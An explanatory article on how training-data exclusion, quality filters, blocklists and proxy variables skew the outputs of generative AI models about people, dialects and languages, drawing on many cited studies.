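# How proxy variables and exclusion from data bias the outputs of generative AI

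## From records about people to generated text and images

Generative AI models produce text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. They learn to do this from enormous collections of writing and pictures, mostly from the web, and their output about people is often skewed. Some groups hardly appear, or appear mainly in stock roles, and some people are treated worse when an organisation uses a model to help make decisions. Researchers call this skew "bias" when it is systematic. It usually concerns a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex or age that law or morality restricts as a basis for treating people differently.

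The prompt "a portrait of a surgeon" doesn't specify the surgeon's sex, but a realistic portrait nearly always shows it, so the model has to supply one. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt to six image models that anyone can download and run, 500 times each with small changes in wording. HunyuanImage 2.1, HiDream-I1-dev and Qwen-Image drew no women. Two versions of Stable Diffusion drew 92% and 97% men, while FLUX.1-dev drew 77% women. In the UK, about 17% of surgeons are women.

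Generated stories show a different pattern, with women as most of the main characters. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten language models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations. Women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of the main characters, depending on the model. In generated images, the skew toward men has not steadily shrunk as models have improved. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, and the share of men went from 77.0% to 77.3%, then 81.0%, then 70.1%.

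### The stages behind one answer

For surgeons, the process begins with hospital hiring, which limits who can appear in a record of surgeons. Editors, photographers and webmasters then choose which of those surgeons to include in photographs and text.

Records also reflect people's tendency to mention what strikes them as unusual. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mention the person's sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Captions that say "mechanic" without mentioning sex therefore disproportionately describe men.

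Developers collect such records in bulk, usually with software that copies web pages, so they get records of people who are prominent online. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 pictures of ophthalmologists from four search engines. The doctor looked younger than 50 in 73% of the pictures, but only 45% of Canadian ophthalmologists are under 50. The likely reason is that younger doctors post more about themselves online.

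Much of the data collected in bulk is junk, so developers apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that selects which documents or images to keep for training. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, had extra training on a subset of LAION with supposedly better-looking images. If a filter scores pictures of some group lower, that group makes up less of the training data, even though nobody decided to remove it.

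Pretraining comes next, the first and largest training stage. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, while an image model typically reconstructs a picture from a copy covered in random noise, with the caption as a hint. After each attempt, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error slightly. These adjustments don't take fairness into account, so if most of the surgeons in the pictures are men, guessing "man" reduces the error.

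A newly pretrained model imitates its training data, which makes it a poor assistant. Post-training then adjusts its behaviour using examples of good answers, human ratings or automatic scores. Chen and colleagues suspect that this stage explains the high share of women in the stories they studied, because GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of these methods, made 82% of its main characters men. This comparison is weak evidence, since GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and data. Another of their results does fit the explanation. In all ten newer models, the order of occupations from most female to most male matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched US labour statistics. Something seems to have raised the share of women in nearly every occupation while keeping the stereotyped order.

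Training produces a set of probabilities. When a user sends a prompt, the software draws from them at random, a step called sampling, so the same prompt gives a new picture each time. One picture of a male surgeon is therefore no evidence of bias. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran four prompts like "a person, photorealistic" 400 times each on two commercial generators. Both depicted more than 96% of the people as white, but Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image skewed towards women and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 towards men.

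Settings and wording still affect the results at this late stage. Many image generators use guidance, a technique that makes pictures match the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied. When FLUX.1-dev generated portraits of surgeons, 5% showed men when the prompt asked for a "beautiful" portrait, compared with 67% for a "corporate" one. Commercial services may also add words to a prompt without showing the user, which is one reason Vandewiele and colleagues tested only models they could run themselves.

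### Where bias enters

Some people are missing from the data early in this chain because of historical exclusion, meaning past practices that kept a group from being recorded, published, studied or preserved. For example, a profession that long refused women has left few old photographs of women working in it. Collection and filtering can then remove some of the people who were recorded. The result is under-representation, where a group's share of the training data is well below its share of the population the model serves.

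Prejudice in the society that made the records is a separate problem from under-representation, because a group can appear often in the data and still be described unfairly. It enters when people write captions, articles and stories, and it can enter again in post-training, since the people who rate a model's answers grew up with the same stereotypes as everyone else. Adding pictures of women surgeons would help with under-representation, but if most of the new pictures show them smiling beside a male colleague, the model will also learn to show them that way.

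Proxy variables matter mostly from the filtering stage onwards. A filter's score is a proxy for a document's quality, and raters' approval is a proxy for the quality of an answer. When someone uses the model, a name in the prompt can be a proxy for a person's sex or ethnicity, even if the prompt doesn't state either.

Tracing a skewed output to its source is hard. Choi, Chung and Sun (2026), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, gave three image generators the same request for a physician specialising in critical care for adults. Women make up 27.3% of these physicians in the United States, but they made up 78.3% in the images from DALL-E 3, 19.7% in those from Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 9.3% in those from Midjourney 6.0. DALL-E 3's high figure may come from a deliberate correction or from unrepresentative training data. Choi and colleagues could not tell which, because the mechanism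 is not public.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

Writers on bias use "proxy" for three things. An input proxy is a feature of the input, such as a name, postcode or dialect, that carries information about a protected attribute. Chen and colleagues used software to guess the sex of the characters in their stories from first names alone, and it was right for 98.77% of the 3,000 stories they checked by hand. A model that reads a CV gets the same information from the applicant's name, even if someone has deleted the line that gives the applicant's sex.

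A target proxy is a measurable quantity that developers use in place of what they want to predict. The developers of a widely used American health-care algorithm wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but had it predict patients' health-care costs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients who were just as ill, so the algorithm selected too few of them. The bias came from the choice to predict costs, so removing race, names or postcodes from the input would not have fixed it.

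A group label, such as "elderly" or "Indian", is a word or category that covers many different people. Auditors depend on such labels too. Gandhi and colleagues put East and South Asian doctors together under "Asian". Gupta and Brown used a classifier with a separate category for Indian faces, and it placed only 0.7% of their 8,000 images there, which the broader label would have hidden.

### Biased compared with what?

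Calling an output biased means comparing it with a baseline, commonly the training data, the real population, or an ideal such as equal numbers. The choice of baseline greatly affects whether images of ophthalmologists count as biased. In addition to their search results, Gandhi and colleagues collected 1,000 such images from four AI generators, and 69% showed men.

| Baseline | Men | AI images (69% men) against this baseline |
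|---|---|---|
| Web-search images, as a substitute for the training data | 64% | 5 points more men |
| Ophthalmologists working in the US | 73% | 4 points fewer men |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 19 points more men |

Depending on the baseline, the same pictures contain slightly too many men, slightly too few, or far too many. The comparison in the top row is the least certain, because search results only approximate what the generators learned from, and a gap of five points is barely larger than chance would explain in samples of this size. The baselines don't always disagree. In the AI images, 81% of the doctors were white, which is above both the search results (74%) and the US profession (69%).

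A little algebra helps to keep the comparisons apart. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, define the bias of a model's output, for some attribute *C*, as the share of outputs with that attribute minus its share in an ideal distribution. They define the bias of the data in the same way:

$$B^{\text{gen}}(C) = P^{\text{gen}}(C) - P^{\text{ideal}}(C), \qquad B^{\text{data}}(C) = P^{\text{data}}(C) - P^{\text{ideal}}(C)$$

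Subtract one from the other and the ideal cancels:

$$B^{\text{gen}}(C) - B^{\text{data}}(C) = P^{\text{gen}}(C) - P^{\text{data}}(C)$$

Compared with an ideal of equal numbers, men are overrepresented by 14 points in the search images and 19 in the AI images. Compared with the US profession, they are underrepresented by 9 points and 4 points. The model increased the share of men by five points whichever ideal is used, so two people with different ideals can agree on what it did to its data. They will still disagree about whether this was an improvement, because it moved the images further from equal numbers and closer to the actual profession.

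Seshadri and colleagues point out that comparing a model's outputs with its training data tests something different from comparing them with the real world. The first comparison tests whether the model reproduces what it learned from, while the second tests the data and the model together. Outputs that are more skewed than the training data show bias amplification.

"The real population" can also be defined in different ways. Women are 17% of surgeons in the UK figure above and 22% in the US figure that Gupta and Brown use. Their figure for scientists, 48% women, averages over physicists (about 20%) and psychologists (about 75%). The share of women also differs by age group. When Choi and colleagues asked for critical care physicians who treat children, 60.3% of Stable Diffusion's images showed women, well above the 49.6% among qualified specialists but statistically indistinguishable from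 the 65.2% among trainees. The images in *Generative AI in Medicine* instead partly matched the current US workforce, but had too few women in most specialties, including general surgery, compared with the doctors now in training.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Should Be Generated?* that statistics cannot settle which baseline is right. They had six leading language models each invent a US chief executive 30 times, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Women are 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents. An invented executive has no true sex, so no single answer is an error. Workforce figures reflect the effects of schooling, promotion and discrimination on who holds the job, and being accurate does not make them the right standard. Zheng and colleagues would use those figures when someone wants to simulate the workforce, but for an open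 request they prefer the resident population, with every resident counted equally.

That preference rests on their stated premise that characters placed "in the United States" should reflect the people who live there, which a reader can reject. The choice of standard matters little for the executives, since 77% is too high by every one of these standards, but it matters a great deal elsewhere. In their full test of 51,840 generated characters, replacing the resident population with equal shares for every category changed the measured divergence for the same outputs by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

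### Harm through portrayal and harm through decisions

Biased outputs can harm a group by how they portray it, most plainly by leaving it out. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared two image generators with staff figures from England's National Health Service, and neither produced any female trauma and orthopaedic surgeons. Appearing more often doesn't guarantee a better portrayal. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers. Hispanic people were over-represented by 17 percentage points overall, and nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic. Even when men and women appear in equal numbers, they can be shown differently. *Strike a POSE* (2026) compares images of men and women in the same occupation, and in its examples the man works while the woman poses or smiles at the camera.

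Unequal decisions or service harm particular people, who lose a job, a loan or a correct answer. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) had language models recommend which job candidates an employer should call back. Most of the models tended to recommend women for lower-paid jobs. The pay gap ranged from 9 log points (roughly 9% less) with Llama-3.1 to 84 log points (about 57% less) with Ministral. Service can also be unequal when no decision about a person's prospects is involved. The 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, as Balestri recounts, found that commercial face-analysis software identified the sex of lighter-skinned men nearly perfectly but got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong more than 30% of the time.

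## How groups come to be missing from training data

Writing by or about a group of people has to pass through several steps before a model can learn from it. People have to make a record, scan it if it is on paper, and put it online. A developer's software then has to collect the page, and the page has to get through the developer's filters. A group can lose material at each step, and the losses multiply. If half the material survives each of five steps, about 3% is left at the end.

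### Before anything reaches the web

Some of what people do and say is never recorded. From 1977 to 1993, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration kept most women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials, so even a complete set of reports from those trials would contain little about how the drugs affected them. Most everyday conversation also goes unrecorded. This matters for African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, because people don't talk to each other the way they write song lyrics or posts. When Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) needed natural AAE speech for an experiment in *Data Caricatures*, they took 11,787 passages from a linguists' archive of transcripts. They note that such text is not widely available online.

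Other groups are written about, but mainly by outsiders. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) gathers figures on who writes the texts that language models learn from. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men, and few of them come from rural areas. The ten people English Wikipedia mentioned most often were seven US presidents, two figures from Christianity and Queen Victoria. A rural town may appear in many articles, but people who live elsewhere chose what to write about it.

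People who wrote before the web appear in a collection of web pages only if someone later scanned and posted their work, and many old records are still only on paper. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a collection of English web pages that Google built in 2019 and that many developers have used since. They estimated the age of a million of its pages, and 92% dated from 2011 to 2019.

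Scanning also changes the text, as does machine translation. The website that supplied the most text to C4 was Google's patent archive, which includes old patents that software transcribed from scanned pages, misspelling some words and omitting others. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English. Software translated those that had no English version, so the data includes these inventors' patents but not their original wording.

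The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people do not use the internet (ITU, 2026). They cannot put anything online themselves, though they can still appear in what other people write about them. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Use is also higher in urban areas (82%) than in rural areas (63%). The gap between men and women has narrowed, with 79% of men and 74% of women online.

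### What collection misses

People who are online may not write in their own language there. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*.

Most large text datasets start from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Those pages are spread very unevenly across languages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated and unaudited summary of Common Crawl's own 2026 table, puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages and Amharic at 0.0046%. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers, or 0.8% of the world's population, which is some 60 times its share of pages. The October 2026 crawl held 2.16 billion pages, so if the shares were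 the same in that crawl, about 274,000 pages were in Gujarati and 99,000 in Amharic.

English speakers are also unevenly represented. Dodge and colleagues looked up where a sample of 175,000 pages from C4 were hosted and found that just over half were on servers in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although these four countries have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States. The figures exaggerate the gap, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia. They also describe C4 after filtering, so collection does not account for the whole gap.

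Some developers collect only web pages that a particular community recommends. To train GPT-2, OpenAI took pages linked in posts with at least three upvotes on the discussion site Reddit. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of this dataset, and found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The most common sources were large British and American news outlets.

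To be used for training an image model, a picture also needs a caption. Collectors usually take the caption from the alt-text, a description that website owners can add for people who use screen readers. Many owners don't add one, and pictures without a usable description are left out of the dataset even though they are public. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of the images on home pages had no alt-text. Of the images that had it, 10.9% had useless text, such as the word "blank".

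### How a quality filter works

A crawl of the web is full of privacy policies, stray computer code, pornography and spam. To remove these, developers may delete pages that contain words on a blocklist, or apply simple rules about length and repetition. Language detectors remove pages that don't look like English. Many developers also use a quality classifier, which learns from examples what to keep.

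Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its language model of 2020. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose texts to stand for high quality. In the rebuilt version these were Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, with 80 million words from each.
2. Take 240 million words of randomly chosen web pages to stand for low quality.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart by the words and short phrases in them.
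4. Score every page in the crawl, and drop those with low scores.

The classifier is a logistic regression. If $x_j(d)$ measures how much document $d$ uses the word or phrase $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight that training gave it, the score is

$$P(\text{high quality} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(b + \sum_j w_j x_j(d)\right)}}$$

where $b$ is a constant. A phrase that is common in Wikipedia and rare on the wider web gets a positive weight and raises the score of any page that contains it. Nothing in the formula concerns whether a page is true, useful or well written. "High quality" only means that the page resembles the texts from step 1, so the score is a target proxy.

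The last step, selecting pages by their scores, varies. The RedPajama dataset excludes pages that scored under 0.25 on a similar classifier, while OpenAI sampled pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be kept. Some newer filters use a language model's ratings instead of reference texts. For FineWeb-Edu, a dataset from 2024, Llama 3 rated sample pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier trained on those ratings scored the rest.

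### Whose writing resembles the reference texts

To find out whose writing this kind of filter removes, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high schools had published in their newspapers between 2010 and 2019. They chose school newspapers because they needed texts of one type from many places. They used postcodes to link each school to census figures, scored the articles with the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, and ran a regression to separate the effects of wealth, education and location.

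The average score of a school's articles rose by one percentage point for each doubling of local home values, each 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, and each 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population. Each effect is small, but they tend to occur together. The regression predicts a score about 12 points higher for a school in a fully urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees than for one in a fully rural county where 15% do and homes cost a quarter as much. Even so, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

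The filter has no information about house prices. They probably affect its scores through subject and style, since a well-funded school can produce a newspaper that looks more like a professional one. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9. A student who writes a short personal piece about a local restaurant is therefore at a disadvantage, even if the piece is good.

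The filter's scores barely agreed with other ways of judging text, which weakens the argument that professional style is a fair sign of quality. Articles from factually unreliable news sites scored about as well as those from reliable ones. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the topic predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored nearly 70 points above essays about whether to travel in a group, which tended to contain personal stories. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

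In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test from school newspapers to 10.3 million websites. They chose sites with an "about me" or "about us" page and used software to extract the owner's occupation, interests and location. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. In one simulation, a GPT-3-style filter removed the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, but 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents'. When they instead kept only the top 10% of all pages, news correspondents kept 38% of theirs and historians 34%.

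Subject matter explains much of this pattern, because Wikipedia covers history extensively and home inspection very little. Social standing also played some part, since pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on every model-based quality filter. Unexpectedly, pages by individuals survived more often than pages by organisations, which were shorter and more repetitive. Also unexpectedly, a country's scores had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product, so the link with wealth that Gururangan and colleagues found within the United States doesn't simply apply worldwide.

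Region mattered more for the language detectors. With one widely used detector, CLD2, pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues read some of the paragraphs that detectors had marked as not English. Some were in English but full of the names of local people, places and products. Others were in another language, because the page gave the same content in two languages. Developers usually apply a detector to a whole page, so if a shop in Taipei adds a Chinese translation to its page, the English text can be removed too.

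### Image filters and shrinking shares

Image datasets are usually filtered by how well each caption fits its picture. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns the picture and the caption into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the two match. The makers of LAION, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, kept only pairs whose similarity exceeded a threshold. DataComp, a later project that compares ways of choosing image data, kept the top 30%. Hong and colleagues repeated the DataComp filtering on 12.8 million pairs and compared the data before and after.

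Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software to label the sex of the people in about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. They call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that a group that already has fewer pictures also loses a larger fraction of them.

The effect of any filter on two groups, *A* and *B*, follows from how often each gets through. If $n$ is the number of items before filtering, $n'$ the number after, and $p$ the fraction that passes, then

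$$\frac{n'_A}{n'_B} = \frac{n_A}{n_B} \times \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

Here the filter raised the ratio of men to women from 1.421 to 1.639, which means pictures of men were about 15% more likely to pass. The pass rates differed by only a few percentage points, roughly 29% for men and 25% for women, but this cut women's share of the pictures from 41% to 38%. A second filter with the same disparity would raise the ratio to about 1.89. Developers usually apply several filters in a row, so disparities too small to notice in any one filter can add up. This would not count as bias amplification, because the skew is already in the training data before the model learns from it.

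Filtering with CLIP changed the mix of languages in the data more than the balance between the sexes. Pairs with English captions made up 35.5% of the data before filtering, and 48% of them passed, compared with 30% of all pairs. English would therefore make up about 57% of the filtered set. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those mentioning other identities, even though nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive content.

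Smaller groups were not always filtered out more often. When Hong and colleagues sorted the faces by race, using a method based on CLIP itself, faces in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least, with White and Latino faces in between. Software assigned all these labels, and it makes mistakes. The study also can't separate the effect of who is in a picture from the effect of which website posted it. If websites in some countries have poorer captions, their pictures would fail more often even if the filter had no bias about people.

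### The C4 blocklist and African American English

A blocklist is cruder than a classifier. To build C4, Google deleted every page that contained any word from a list originally made to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. The list includes slurs and sexual terms, including the word "sex". Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

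The researchers also estimated which variety of English each page was in, using a 2016 classifier trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to census data on race. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages labelled as AAE, compared with 32% for English associated with Hispanic Americans and 6.2% for English associated with white Americans. One reason AAE pages were removed more often is that the list includes slurs that Black speakers use among themselves without offence.

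The blocklist was also more likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race. In a hand-checked sample of deleted pages, most of those containing "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, but 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither. These harmless pages included discussions of same-sex marriage.

Deas and colleagues then asked how much AAE remains in modern datasets. They ran the same classifier on 12 public, mostly English datasets, sampling the four largest, and counted the documents for which AAE was the most likely label.

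| Dataset | Documents labelled AAE | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | 9 |
| RedPajama | 0.007% | 70 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% | 100 |
| FineWeb | 0.03% | 300 |
| C4 | 0.07% | 700 |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% | 1,100 |
| Dolma | 0.12% | 1,200 |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | 1,800 |

Black Americans are about 14% of the US population, but the expected share of web pages in AAE is lower, because many Black Americans do not speak AAE and those who do often write in a more standard English. Still, the shares are tiny, and they vary 200-fold between datasets. RedPajama-v2 has the highest share and has had little filtering, though its figure comes from a sample and could be as low as 0.09%. FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that scored highest for educational value, has had some of the strictest filtering. Selecting it cut the AAE share about thirtyfold.

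The C4 figures also show that the blocklist explains little of the shortage. Without it, AAE would still make up only about one document in 900. Most of the loss happened earlier, because people had not written the text or had not posted it on pages that Common Crawl visits, or because C4's other filters had removed it.

Deas and colleagues tested newer methods by applying 16 filters to equal numbers of AAE and mainstream white English documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text. In a second test, with AAE from different sources, most of the filters scored conversation transcripts higher than tweets and lyrics. A shortage of natural AAE in the training data may therefore be due more to its scarcity online than to the filters.

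### Doubts about the dialect classifier

All these counts depend on a classifier that is often wrong about web pages. Deas and colleagues had three native AAE speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 documents drawn from C4 and its blocklisted pages, most of which the classifier had labelled as AAE with high probability. The readers found features of AAE in 44.7% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 90% or more.

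Many of the wrongly labelled documents were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which the classifier, trained on tweets, mistook for AAE. Others were in different varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole. Weighted by the size of each band, the readers' judgements imply that about 42% of the C4 documents that the classifier gave at least a 50% probability of being AAE contain any. The true share could therefore be well below the figures in the table. It could also be higher if the classifier misses a lot of AAE, which the study did not measure.

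The errors also weaken the result about the 16 filters. That test used documents with a probability of 80% or more, the range where the readers rejected most of the labels. If the RedPajama-v2 documents were like those in C4, many of the "AAE" texts were lists of keywords, and a good filter should give those low scores. The finding about the blocklist is better supported. The readers found AAE more often in the deleted pages than in those that remained. A separate program that looks for 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", found each of them less often after the blocklist was applied.

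### Present but misdescribed

Counting documents doesn't measure their quality. Of the C4 documents in which the readers found features of AAE, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these judgments are errors, since readers in an earlier study had doubts about 21% of AAE texts that people had written. But many of the C4 examples were plainly not ordinary speech. Most of the doubtful ones seemed to be machine-generated. Others came from companies' social media accounts, including one that told customers to "ball out" by clicking a link.

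Song lyrics are also over-represented. About 12% of the documents labelled as AAE in C4, and nearly 15% before the blocklist, shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with a hip-hop song. This measure is rough, because everyday phrases can match by accident and lyrics with altered spelling can be missed. Lyrics are real AAE and an important part of Black culture, but they are performances, and the training data doesn't label them as such. If lyrics make up much of the AAE a model sees, it learns little about everyday uses of AAE, such as asking about a rent increase.

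The readers also judged whether each text was suitable for a language model to produce, and whether it reinforced stereotypes about AAE or its speakers. They rated 28.9% of the texts from C4 as unsuitable and 24.5% as stereotyping. These percentages are not very reliable, because the three readers agreed about suitability only slightly more than chance, and about stereotypes no more than chance. Deas and colleagues take this as a reason to involve more AAE speakers in building models, since three people cannot represent the views of all AAE speakers.

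As with the pictures of women surgeons, adding more text of the same kind would raise the share of AAE without improving the portrayal.

### The case for filtering

Model developers generally don't want to train on unfiltered web text, and minorities have their own reasons to want some of it removed. The C4 blocklist partly worked as intended. In the study by Deas and colleagues, readers found more unsuitable and stereotyping text among the pages it deleted than among those it kept. Without the blocklist, C4 would contain more African American English, but also more abuse of the people who speak it.

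Being left out of training data isn't always a loss. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers never agreed to have their work used for training and would prefer to have it removed. More data about a small community can also put its members' privacy at risk. People may also want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English.

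Filtering can also make models better. DataComp adopted the CLIP filter because models trained on the data it kept did best in its tests, which included recognising objects in photographs. But whether a model counts as better depends on the tests. The standard tests for language models draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, and are unlikely to contain AAE, so a developer who chooses a filter by its test results could remove nearly all the AAE without seeing any score fall. Filtering too strictly can also make models worse at some tasks, as Gao (2021) found with a GPT-3-style classifier (cited in both Gururangan and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues).

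Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. C4's blocklist removed pages on medicine but missed swear words that writers had misspelled or disguised with asterisks. DataComp's makers had removed sexual and violent material before applying CLIP, but Hong and colleagues estimate that about 130 million of the remaining 12.8 billion pairs came from websites devoted to such material.

Most alternatives so far concern what goes into the filters. Dodge and colleagues recommend dropping blocklists. RedPajama-v2 includes scores from many filters alongside its pages, so each developer can decide what to remove. In December 2024, Common Crawl began a project that asks speakers of languages other than English to help widen its language coverage. In 2026, it and several partners released CommonLID, a test of language detectors that covers 109 languages. Developers can use it to find which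 languages their detector fails to recognise before they use the detector to delete billions of pages.

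## What models produce for groups they have rarely seen

Pretraining lowers a model's average error over all its training text. A group that wrote 1% of the text contributes only about 1% of that average, so a model can predict the group's writing badly and still do well overall.

Suppose that in 99% of texts, "September" follows the words "the school year starts in" with probability 0.9. The other 1% come from a country where school usually starts in February, and there the probability is 0.1. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of text apart does best by predicting the average:

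$$0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.892$$

Training typically measures error by how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, which can be expressed in bits. If the true probability is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, its average extra cost is

$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This comes to about 2.4 bits per prediction for the minority's text and 0.0005 bits for the majority's. Weighted by each group's share of the texts, the total is only 0.025 bits. Learning the minority's pattern would reduce the loss on its text from 2.9 bits to 0.5 but barely change the average loss. If learning something else with the same effort could reduce the average by 0.03 bits, training would favour that instead. If the minority had written 10% of the texts, learning its pattern would reduce the average loss by 0.21 bits, over eight times as much.

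A model with enough capacity can learn both patterns, provided the text contains clues to where the writer lives. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested what happens when capacity is limited. They trained small models on a mixture of ordinary web text and invented biographies of 320,000 people. When biographies made up 25% or less of the text, the models memorised almost nothing from them. Above 30%, recall began to climb steadily. Training for longer barely helped. At a share of 20%, one model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none.

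Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem, in which a model allocates its limited capacity where it reduces error most. Larger models have a lower threshold. Removing some people at random also helped, because the remaining biographies then appeared more often. Adding people without increasing their total share of the data can therefore prevent the model from learning about any of them. The exact thresholds don't apply to commercial models, which are far larger and learn facts that many web pages repeat.

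When a model hasn't learned a minority's pattern, it uses the majority's instead. For example, it might tell a pupil that school starts in September when it starts in February in the pupil's country. This can produce wrong facts, poor performance in some languages, and stories whose main character belongs to the majority unless the user asks for someone else.

### Facts that few documents mention

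*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models' accuracy on a question depended on how many pretraining documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. The study also found evidence that this relationship was causal. It estimated that models would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents.

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the title and year of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of them among the newest. Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers used a paper's citation count to estimate how often it appears there. In two public training datasets, more-cited papers tended to appear more often.

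The researchers combined the real authors and the names the model gave into one list, then measured the share of names that appeared in only one of the two sources. If a paper has four authors and the model names two of them plus two other people, four of the six names appear in only one source, an error of 67%. The error exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. Rarely cited papers are common, as 37% of the 1.92 million papers in the full collection had at most two citations. The pattern held in all eight fields, including medicine, where readers may use such references to weigh the evidence for a treatment.

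The models seldom left gaps when they missed a real author, and usually gave a wrong name instead. On average, the share of wrong names in their answers was within one percentage point of the share of real authors they missed. The prompt encouraged this by asking for names only, which left little room for an answer such as "I don't know."

In a multiple-choice version of the test, the models did much better at recognising who wrote little-known papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because a model can't retrieve a fact it has learned, not because it never learned it. Multiple choice is an easier test, though, because a model can sometimes rule out the wrong names without knowing the right ones. In open models, the researchers could also detect how well known a paper was from the model's internal state before it answered. Developers might be able to use that signal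 to make a model express doubt.

*RPDR* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues in which models confused rare facts with more popular ones. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) found that biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B were less accurate for people whose names appear rarely. A generated biography of a local politician may therefore include parts of a more famous person's career.

### Service in poorly covered languages

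In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), who work for the translation company RWS, measured how a language's scarcity in the training data affects translation. They had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three of the models also compared each result with the original and rated how much of the meaning had survived. On a sample of 300, these ratings agreed well with those of three professional linguists (a correlation of 0.78).

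On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the harder sentences was 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. Scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Part of the gap may reflect how much a language differs from English, and the test cannot separate this effect from that of a shortage of data.

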